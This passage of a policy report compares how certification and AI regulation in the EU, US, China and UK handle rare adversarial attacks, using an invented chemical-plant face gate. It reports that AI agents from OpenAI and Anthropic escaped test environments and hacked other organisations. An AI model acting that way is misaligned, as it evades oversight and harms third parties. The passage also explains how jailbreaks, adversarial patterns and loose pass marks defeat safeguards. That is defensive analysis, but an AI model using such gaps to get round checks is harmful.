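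None of the listed face attacks is an adversarial pattern. A laboratory might still include one, because it has to tailor four of the eight harder attack types to the product's technology, with the FIDO Alliance's approval. However, if designing the pattern takes expert knowledge, the attack falls in the highest level, which is not tested. Once the designer publishes the file, anybody with a printer may be able to use it. The alliance does not score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, though it expects to change the levels as knowledge spreads.

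A quality check could also exclude the pattern by accident. Laboratories must confirm that each fake is good enough to match the enrolled person, and one permitted way is to test it on a different biometric system with attack detection turned off. This makes sense for a photograph or a mask, which copies a face. But a pattern that exploits a quirk in the gate's own model might fail on the other system, and the laboratory could then reject it as badly made.

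Vendors also learn the recipes and materials for the chosen attacks well before the tests. This helps laboratories work consistently and gives vendors time to fix real weaknesses. But the results mainly show how the product copes with attacks its developers could prepare for. An assessor who relied on them for the gate would still need a test in which the attackers choose their method after seeing the defence.

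In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly into the system. For selfie checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to document its protections against this, and the laboratory checks only the documentation. The alliance may add penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, to a later version of its requirements.

Attackers can also try more than once. Selfie checks must stop a user after five transactions, but laboratories normally turn this limit off during tests and report the attack success rate for a single transaction. If an attack works 7% of the time and the transactions are independent, an attacker who gets five has a 30% chance of getting in. That may be tolerable on a phone, which the attacker has to steal first. But anybody can walk up to a chemical plant's gate, and one success lets them in, so a 7% limit could be too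 lenient there.

The FIDO Alliance adds new attacks to its tests when it revises its requirements, as it did with deepfake videos in 2023. Its certification policy, *FIDO Biometric Component Certification* (2021), has a section on changes after certification. But, as under the AI Act, a new attack pattern is not a change to the product, so it would not necessarily trigger a new test. Plant operators would be safer with a contract that requires a new test in such cases.

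### Medical devices: ease of exploitation instead of probability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices can be sold in the United States. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes what the agency wants from manufacturers before approval. This guidance is not binding, but federal law sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port can be enough.

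Manufacturers of medical devices usually assess safety risks under the ISO 14971 standard, which considers the probability and severity of harm. The FDA recommends a separate security assessment alongside it. People can cause security failures intentionally, and the FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. It therefore recommends that manufacturers assess exploitability, which is how easily somebody could take advantage of a weakness.

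The guidance gives the example of a software fault that a clinical user encounters only occasionally in normal use, so the manufacturer reasonably judges the risk acceptable. An attacker who works out what triggers the fault can make it happen continuously. The frequency in normal use was accurate, but it does not apply to an attack. The gate's clean record against ordinary strangers is misleading about attackers for the same reason.

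The FDA also expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so one that a penetration tester can exploit before approval will probably be easier for real attackers to exploit later. Manufacturers should therefore assume the worst case or justify a milder estimate that holds for the device's whole life. They should remove any weakness listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities already under attack.

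Under this approach, the gate's manufacturer could not argue that nobody has yet worn the pattern at a real plant. The laboratory has already made the pattern work, so the manufacturer would have to explain what stops other people from doing the same. It could answer that the design is hard to obtain or that a guard watches every entrance. An assessor can check either claim, unlike a low count of past attacks.

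Under this approach, manufacturers may spend money on attacks that nobody would ever attempt. The FDA reduces this problem by asking for documentation in proportion to the security risk and accepting a reasoned estimate of exploitability in place of the worst case. But assessors judge exploitability rather than measure it, so two of them could grade the same weakness differently. For the gate, the assessor would do well to ask for both the 20% success rate and the effort needed to achieve it.

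The evidence should include a threat model, which describes possible attacks and the assumptions behind the defences. The FDA suggests, for instance, assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network. Manufacturers should also submit results from several kinds of tests:

- tests of whether each security measure works against the threats in the model
- fuzz tests, which feed the device malformed or unexpected inputs
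- penetration tests, with details of the testers' independence, expertise, methods and time

If an outside company did the testing, the FDA asks for its original report. A manufacturer that postpones a fix should explain why and say when the update will arrive. These requests would improve the gate's file, where the figure of 20 successes in 100 attempts does not show who designed the pattern or how long the work took.

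The FDA also asks how one attack could harm several patients. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once, with too few staff to watch every patient. A per-device average would hide this risk because the harm comes from simultaneous failures. The gates have a similar weakness because all 200 plants use the same model.

The FDA's guidance sets no maximum attack success rate. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria and the FDA reviews them, but a single weakness can still keep a device off the market. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate further data, the FDA would probably refuse to find the software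 substantially equivalent, since a successful attack could make the alarms unreliable even if their average rate of false alarms were low.

### Medical devices after approval, and changes to the model

Manufacturers of cyber devices must submit a plan for how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after approval. Federal law requires them to issue updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, they must issue an update as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. The FDA refers manufacturers to its 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, for how to assess exploitability and recognise an uncontrolled risk.

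The FDA recommends tracking the share of known vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has fixed, how long each fix takes, and how long the fix then takes to reach devices in use. The last figure would be useful for the gates, because if the manufacturer retrains the model within a week but half of the plants install it a year later, an attacker can choose a plant that still runs the old model.

These rules suit ordinary software better than machine learning. A programmer can often fix faulty code with a small change and test it. If a printed pattern fools a model, there may be no single faulty line to fix, so the manufacturer might have to retrain the model, which can also alter its behaviour on other inputs. The software inventory that the law requires would list the program's components but would not by itself reveal poisoned training data.

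The FDA also gives examples of changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, for which manufacturers can submit less documentation. One is an algorithm change that does not affect the architecture, software structure or connectivity. Retraining a neural network often fits that description, because it changes the model's weights and keeps its structure. Yet retraining can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks, as it could at the gate, or introduce a backdoor if somebody has tampered with the new data. The FDA says the list is only a general guide and that it intends to consider known security concerns for any change.

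Predetermined change control plans, described in FDA guidance, could be used to require new attack tests after a model is retrained. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. If the test methods cover only accuracy, the manufacturer could follow the plan and still release a model that is easier to attack. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does list data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider.

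### Vehicles: approval of the maker and the model

A vehicle manufacturer needs type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the same design. UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles, makes cybersecurity part of that approval. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and has a vehicle tested, but the regulation doesn't set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

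Manufacturers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for this work, although the regulation does not oblige them to. Under the standard, they rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, and combine this with the severity of the impact. Like the FDA's approach, this method largely replaces the historical frequency of attacks with the effort they require. Each threat scenario gets its own risk value, so low values for other scenarios can't offset a high one. The manufacturer can still decide to accept a risk, so the authority has to examine the reasons.

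These rules don't clearly cover stickers that make a car misread a road sign. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and the attacker never touches the vehicle. The stickers could count as an attack on the camera system through its input, or only as a change to the road. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, deals mainly with errors and inadequate performance in AI components. If the security team regards the stickers as a perception problem and the safety team regards them as sabotage, neither may test them. An approval authority can prevent this by asking which team is responsible.

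The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include security requirements and an indicative safety target, based on accident data, of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Few, if any, past accidents involved attacks on automated driving systems. The security assessment therefore has to cover attacks that would work on every car in a fleet, because meeting the target in ordinary traffic is little evidence of safety against them.

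Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks after approval, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. If the response is inadequate, the authority can require the manufacturer to correct it, rather than waiting for the manufacturer's next product change.

### Aircraft: strict numbers for failures, separate rules for attacks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has some of the strictest numerical targets in any industry. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which EASA's guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so a reliable engine can't compensate for a dangerous flight control system.

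Numerical safety targets work best when engineers can estimate how often components fail and whether the failures are independent. An attacker chooses the moment and can trigger several failures together, so those estimates do not carry over to attacks. EASA has a separate security requirement for large aeroplanes that covers intentional unauthorised electronic interactions with their systems and networks. Manufacturers assess these threats in a security process that runs alongside the safety analysis.

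Machine learning makes it harder to show that software meets even the ordinary safety requirements. In their 2021 survey, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse summarise the basic rule as requiring systems to perform safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. They expected that rule to stay the same for models that stop learning before installation. They thought the gap was in the industry standards that manufacturers use to show compliance.

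Those standards require engineers to trace each line of code to a written requirement. A trained network's behaviour comes from learned numbers that nobody can trace this way. Vidot and colleagues give the example of software that finds a runway in camera images. Engineers can't write down how a runway might look in every combination of weather, light and sensor error, so they may use millions of images instead. They then have to describe the conditions in which the software will operate and show that the images represent those conditions well enough.

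Vidot and colleagues' account of adversarial robustness shows how a safety analysis can leave out attackers. They define it as giving the same output when the input varies within some region, and connect it to abnormal inputs such as noise, unusual cases and sensor malfunctions. They mention inputs crafted to defeat the model, but list physical attacks as a separate topic outside their focus. Tests of small input changes can reveal real weaknesses, whatever causes the changes, but they don't cover someone painting misleading marks beside a runway, which may change the image greatly and keep fooling the model in every aircraft that approaches.

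The security rules may not cover those marks either. The aviation industry's usual definition of unauthorised electronic interaction excludes physical attacks, and paint on the ground is arguably one. An assessor would need to add the scenario to the safety analysis and assume that somebody has placed the marks, because nobody could defend a probability of one in a billion flight hours. EASA has started to fill the gap in the standards and opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025.

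When an approved aircraft turns out to be unsafe, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every affected aircraft, even if nobody has changed the aircraft since approval. The gates' operators would benefit from an equivalent power, because a newly published pattern could make all 200 gates unsafe on the same day.

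## What rules for general-purpose models require

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act has separate rules for these models but none for single-purpose models on their own. The Act therefore covers the gate's face-matching model only as part of the whole gate.

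An average failure rate is even less informative for a general-purpose model than for the gate. The gate has one job, so the laboratory can at least describe its ordinary use. People use a chatbot to write code, summarise contracts or ask about symptoms, and the mix changes whenever a company builds a new product on the model. The average therefore depends heavily on which requests the testers choose.

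The harm from a single failure also varies enormously. Suppose a saboteur targeting one of the 200 chemical plants asks a chatbot how to release toxic gas from a storage tank. The chatbot normally refuses such requests, but a jailbreak gets a full answer. The saboteur needs only that one answer, yet if the chatbot handles ten million other requests that day without a mistake, its failure rate is about one in ten million.

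The saboteur can also keep the instructions and pass them on. If the jailbreak itself spreads, other people can try it on every product that uses the same model until the provider blocks it. A provider that has released the model for download can't recall the copies.

### The EU: adversarial testing and the Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how often one may succeed.

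*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a provider can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under *Article 55*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

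Signatories must always assess four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They must also look for others. "Asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm, can point to a systemic risk. A provider therefore can't dismiss a jailbreak merely because few people would use it.

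### Risk tiers, safeguards and margins for error

For each of the four risks, the provider defines tiers, mainly by what the model can do. A tier might be "can guide someone with no training in chemistry through making a toxic gas". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached so far. The provider puts them in a framework that it must finalise at least two weeks before release. The provider also decides which risks are acceptable, and with which safeguards.

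Tiers based on capability help with rare attacks. If a model can't work out how to make a toxic gas, no jailbreak can extract the instructions, so nobody has to search for every possible jailbreak. Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. They may still miss an ability, and as models improve, fewer providers will be able to argue that theirs lack dangerous ones.

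Once a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on safeguards, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The Code requires these safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including against jailbreaks and against further training that removes the refusals. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. The Code doesn't define "sufficiently", so providers could disagree about whether a jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts is acceptable.

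The provider must judge each risk separately as well as the overall risk, so good results on manipulation can't offset a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions. But the Code doesn't expressly forbid pooling the results of different attacks within a single risk. One kind of jailbreak that always works could be hidden in an average with 99 kinds that always fail, just as the printed pattern was hidden among the gate's ordinary trials. An assessor should insist on seeing the success rate for the most successful kind of attack.

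The provider must also include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model's abilities, for tests that did not bring out everything the model can do, and for people who get around the safeguards. This is the Code's most direct provision for attacks that nobody has found yet, but the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the Code gives no method for calculating it. For example, if the testers' best jailbreak works 1% of the time, the provider still has to decide how much better outsiders might do.

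### Who tests the model, and what the AI Office sees

Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test the model as well. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A signatory may go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty.

The provider can also skip external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. These conditions give little protection against rare attacks, because a retrained model can have the same scores and a new weakness that nobody has noticed.

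In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models. But the adversarial testing duty in Article 55 does not mention outside testers, and Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice could therefore dispute her reading.

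The provider reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If an attack works 20% of the time, as the gate's pattern does, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five samples will include a successful attack, so the AI Office would be wise to use its right to request more.

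### Continuing duties instead of approval before sale

Under the Code, the provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. This is not a conformity assessment, so no notified body examines the model and nobody issues a certificate. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter interim report without delay. The public may therefore be using the model before any official has read the full evidence.

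After release, however, the Code is stricter about new attacks than the rules for the gate, which do not require a new conformity assessment when a new attack appears. The provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A newly published jailbreak that defeats the main safeguard would normally give it such grounds, even if the provider has not changed the model.

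Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must generally give enough independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access gives outsiders a chance to find attacks that the original tests missed. The Code protects evaluators from retaliation if they follow certain rules, and providers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

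*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, a power it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission has few people to check providers' claims; *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers who object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

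The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations and monitoring after release among the subjects. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

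The Commission later sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information.

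The outcome is hard to predict because the Act has exemptions for research and because lawyers dispute how far it reaches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. These cases also concern models that attacked others during tests, not people who attacked a model. Even a decision against the companies might not settle how well safeguards must withstand a jailbreak.

### China: a test bank with pass marks

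China uses numerical pass marks. Its rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document describing how to do the assessment. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, adopted the document's main thresholds. The standard is formally a recommended one, but the filing process gives providers a strong reason to follow it.

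| What the test examines | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers harmless questions | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse almost everything. For the first row, providers check the answers with human reviewers, keyword searches and automatic classifiers. The 90% pass mark applies to each method.

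The question bank covers 31 risks, including terrorism, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. TC260-003 requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in its first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, but the pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately.

If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5%, comfortably above the limit. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and pass.

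A high pass rate is also weak evidence that a model will refuse people who rephrase their questions to get around the safeguards. The standard sets no separate pass mark for jailbreaks, and a model that refuses every plainly worded question may answer the same questions when an attacker disguises them. A rude answer and usable weapon instructions each count as one failure in the score. Providers also know the categories in advance, so they can train the model to handle typical questions.

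Other duties cover part of this gap. Providers must monitor inputs for malicious attacks and reassess the service after important updates. TC260-003 also requires them to take measures such as suspending users who enter illegal requests, or obvious attempts to elicit illegal content, three times in a row or five times in a day. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, and about an 87% chance in 100. However, suspension works only if the provider's filter recognises the attempts, and an attacker can open more accounts.

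### The United States: disclosure, penalties and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

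The law focuses on severe rare events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This could include a chemical attack carried out with expert-level help from a model. But the law doesn't require a particular attack test, a maximum attack success rate or an independent audit. A developer could comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators.

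New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One severe jailbreak could have put a developer in breach. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's approach of published frameworks, incident reports and penalties.

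At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor goes beyond what California requires, but the accord is not legally enforceable. How much the audits help with rare attacks will depend on their scope, because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own procedures may never try to break the safeguards.

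### The United Kingdom: tests without a licence

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release, and its experts try to defeat the models' safeguards. It is part of the government's technology department and is not a regulator. Companies give it access by agreement, and no law requires them to get its approval. If its testers found a jailbreak that always worked, they could tell the company and advise ministers, but they could not block the release.

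The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection but is also voluntary. Regulators of particular products, such as medical devices, can still act when a company builds a model into a product they oversee.

### Who can stop a release because of one attack

EU and Chinese law allow authorities to stop a general-purpose model because of a single severe attack, but neither makes this automatic.

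| | Before release | After release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Code signatories must hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable | The Commission can request restrictions, withdrawal or recall | Articles 55 and 93 of the AI Act |
| China | Authorities can decline the filing | Authorities can order the provider to suspend the service | 2023 rules on generative AI services |
| California and New York | No power to block | Penalties for breaking the duties | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
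| White House accord | No power to block | No legal penalties | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | No power to block | No power to withdraw | None |

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It doesn't require a minimum number of successful attacks or a poor average result. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

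It is less clear whether the Commission could act before a model's first release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But the Act does not require every model to wait for the Commission's permission, so the Commission would first have to learn of the attack. Whether a model vulnerable to a severe jailbreak is released therefore depends mainly on the provider's own judgement.

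In China, a model can meet the standard despite a severe jailbreak if its overall scores are high enough. Officials can still consider the jailbreak when deciding on the filing, and can test the model with their own questions. Under the 2023 rules, they can also order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach of the rules or if the breach is serious.

California's law has a more limited effect. If a developer promises in its published framework not to release a model whose safeguards fail a certain test, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing such a model anyway. The developer can avoid the penalty by making a less specific promise or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons.

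## Choosing which attackers and harms the assessment must cover

Most of the rules described so far require some defence against attacks, but they leave the choice of attackers largely to the manufacturer or the laboratory. That choice can decide the result, since the gate might stop every printed photograph and still let in one in five people wearing the right pattern. A threat model records this choice by stating who the attackers are, what they know and can do, and what they want.

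### From harms to attackers

Researchers often start with the attack technique. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a standard threat model in which a network counts as robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of maliciously altered test inputs. The paper finds it unclear how this model applies to deployed systems, where attackers also have other methods. The vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 starts instead with the possible damage. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), the manufacturer first identifies what needs protecting and what could happen to it, rates the feasibility of attacks in the fifth step, and finally decides how to treat each risk.

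An assessor could begin the gate's threat model like this:

| Harm | Who might want it | What they may know | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder releases toxic gas | A saboteur | Whatever months of work can uncover | The outside of any gate, perhaps a gate bought second-hand |
| Somebody steals chemicals | A thief | Methods published online | The outside of one gate |
| An intruder enters under a colleague's name, and the colleague gets the blame | A former employee | Shift times, staff photographs, the guards' habits | The outside of a familiar gate |
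| The gate refuses a fire crew during an emergency | A saboteur or an extortionist | How the manufacturer trains and updates the model | The training data or the update server |

The last row shows the advantage of starting with harms. The laboratory counted only strangers who got in, so its tests would never reveal an attack that keeps authorized people out. That attacker also needs no access to the gate. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets security requirements for five phases, from design to end of life. Going through each phase is a simple way to find attackers who act before installation.

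The assessment must also consider how many tries an attacker gets. If each gate locks a person out after three failures but does not alert the other plants, an attacker willing to travel to all 200 plants has 600 tries. Consider a weak pattern that works on 0.5% of attempts, far below the FIDO Alliance's 7% limit. If the tries are independent, it has about a 1.5% chance of working at least once in three tries and about a 95% chance in 600. Adding an alarm shared by all the plants could therefore improve safety more than improving the model.

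The assessor also has to consider which attacks the rest of the system would stop. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries, and an attacker has to get past every layer. The system's delayed responses also make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. An entry gate is easier for them to study because it either opens or stays shut within seconds. A guard or a badge check may add a useful layer, if tests show that it stops the attack.

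### Scoring the effort an attack needs

This exercise can produce dozens of possible attacks, so the assessor needs a consistent way to decide which ones the gate must withstand. Evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, use a score called attack potential, which measures the effort an attack requires. The framework's evaluation method, *CEM:2022* (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045, adds up points for five factors to get this score.

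The table applies its scale to the printed pattern. The scores, like the gate, are invented. They are for a case in which a machine-learning expert needs a month to design the pattern, learns from a supplier's confidential document which face-matching model the gate uses, and makes several trial visits. The expert then publishes the pattern file.

| Factor | Scale | Designing and using the pattern | Using the published pattern |
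|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | One month: 4 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke kinds) | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
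| Total | | 21 | 1 |

An attacker with "Basic" potential can carry out an attack that totals up to 9 points. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). Before the evaluation, the developer chooses which level of attacker the product should resist. The product then fails if even one attack at or below that level succeeds, however many others it stops.

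The unpublished pattern scores 21 points, so an attacker needs High potential to use it. A gate evaluated against Moderate attackers would pass, and the evaluator would record the pattern as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attackers can't exploit. After publication, the gate would fail at every level, although neither the gate nor the pattern has changed. Since one intruder could release toxic gas, the assessor should require resistance to attackers with High potential from the start. The gate would then fail even before publication.

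A single total can hide how easy an attack is to repeat. Smartcard evaluators therefore score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, and the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) mentions scripts published on the internet when explaining why. The evaluators still add the two scores together. For the gate, the assessor should also look at the second score alone, because the designer can take the finished pattern to the other 199 plants without repeating the month's work. A presentation by the attack experts of GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic".

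The success rate is not one of the five factors, so a pattern that works on 20% of attempts could get the same score as one that works every time. Common Criteria partly allows for this by letting an evaluator change a rating if an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, or extrapolate from a first test to show that repeated attempts would probably succeed. The gate's report should therefore give the success rate and the number of tries alongside the score.

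### How much the scores depend on assumptions

Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci point out in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* that ISO/SAE 21434 took its attack potential method from ISO/IEC 18045. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how feasibility and impact together give a risk level from 1 to 5. If the impact is severe, the pattern's risk level would be 3 before publication and 5 afterwards.

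A small change in the assumptions can change the rating. Suppose the expert needs two months instead of one. Under the Common Criteria, the total rises from 21 to 24 and stays in the High band. On the example scale for ISO/SAE 21434 in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), any time between one and six months scores 17 points, so the total rises to 34 and the feasibility falls from low to very low. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) attributes a different scale to the same standard, on which that range scores only 4. The assessor should check the standard itself and record the scale used.

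*Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows that the rating of a single attack path can vary widely. The points for time and expertise can change by up to 16 as expert knowledge changes, and the points for window of opportunity can differ by up to 10 depending on the attacker's access. The high, medium and low rating bands are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so the same path with the same major impact can have a risk level anywhere from 1 to 4.

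Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to choose different points, which a numerical system can't prevent. Research offers little help with the choice. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort. Many papers count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

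An attack potential score is still useful if the assessor writes down the reason for each number. Anyone can then see that the gate's 21 points depend on a secret file and one expert's month of work, and rescore the attack when either assumption fails.

### Why attacks have no stable frequency

A low score means an attack is easy, but doesn't tell the assessor how often anybody will try it. The expected number of intrusions per year is

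$$I = N \times s,$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per year and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The laboratory can measure *s* for a given attacker and pattern, as it did when it found 20%. It can't measure *N*, which depends on people outside the laboratory.

Past frequency is often a reasonable guide to ordinary faults such as dirty lenses, but not to attacks. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software company itemis, explains that security ratings don't use probabilities of occurrence because attackers choose the path that takes the least effort. Common Criteria likewise states that it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, unless the motivation is extremely high or low.

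Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the weakness at 100 of the 200 plants. An attacker who knows which plants have the fix will target one of the others, so the number of intrusions may not fall at all. If the problem were a random fault that struck all plants equally, the fix would halve the number of failures.

Attackers also respond to defences. If the manufacturer retrains the model and the pattern's success rate drops from 20% to 1%, attackers may design another pattern, switch to masks or follow an employee through the gate. The original pattern's 1% success rate would then be of little use for predicting future intrusions.

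Finally, attackers copy methods that work. The earlier estimate of one intrusion every five years assumed one attempt a year. If the pattern is published and 50 people a year each try it once, the 200 plants can expect ten intrusions a year in total. The two factors in the formula are therefore not independent, because a higher success rate attracts more attempts. A manufacturer that multiplies the current number of attempts by a new pattern's success rate will underestimate the risk.

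The assessor should therefore record the two probabilities separately in the file, even if the final decision takes an estimate of attack attempts into account.

### The argument that attacks matter only where there is an adversary

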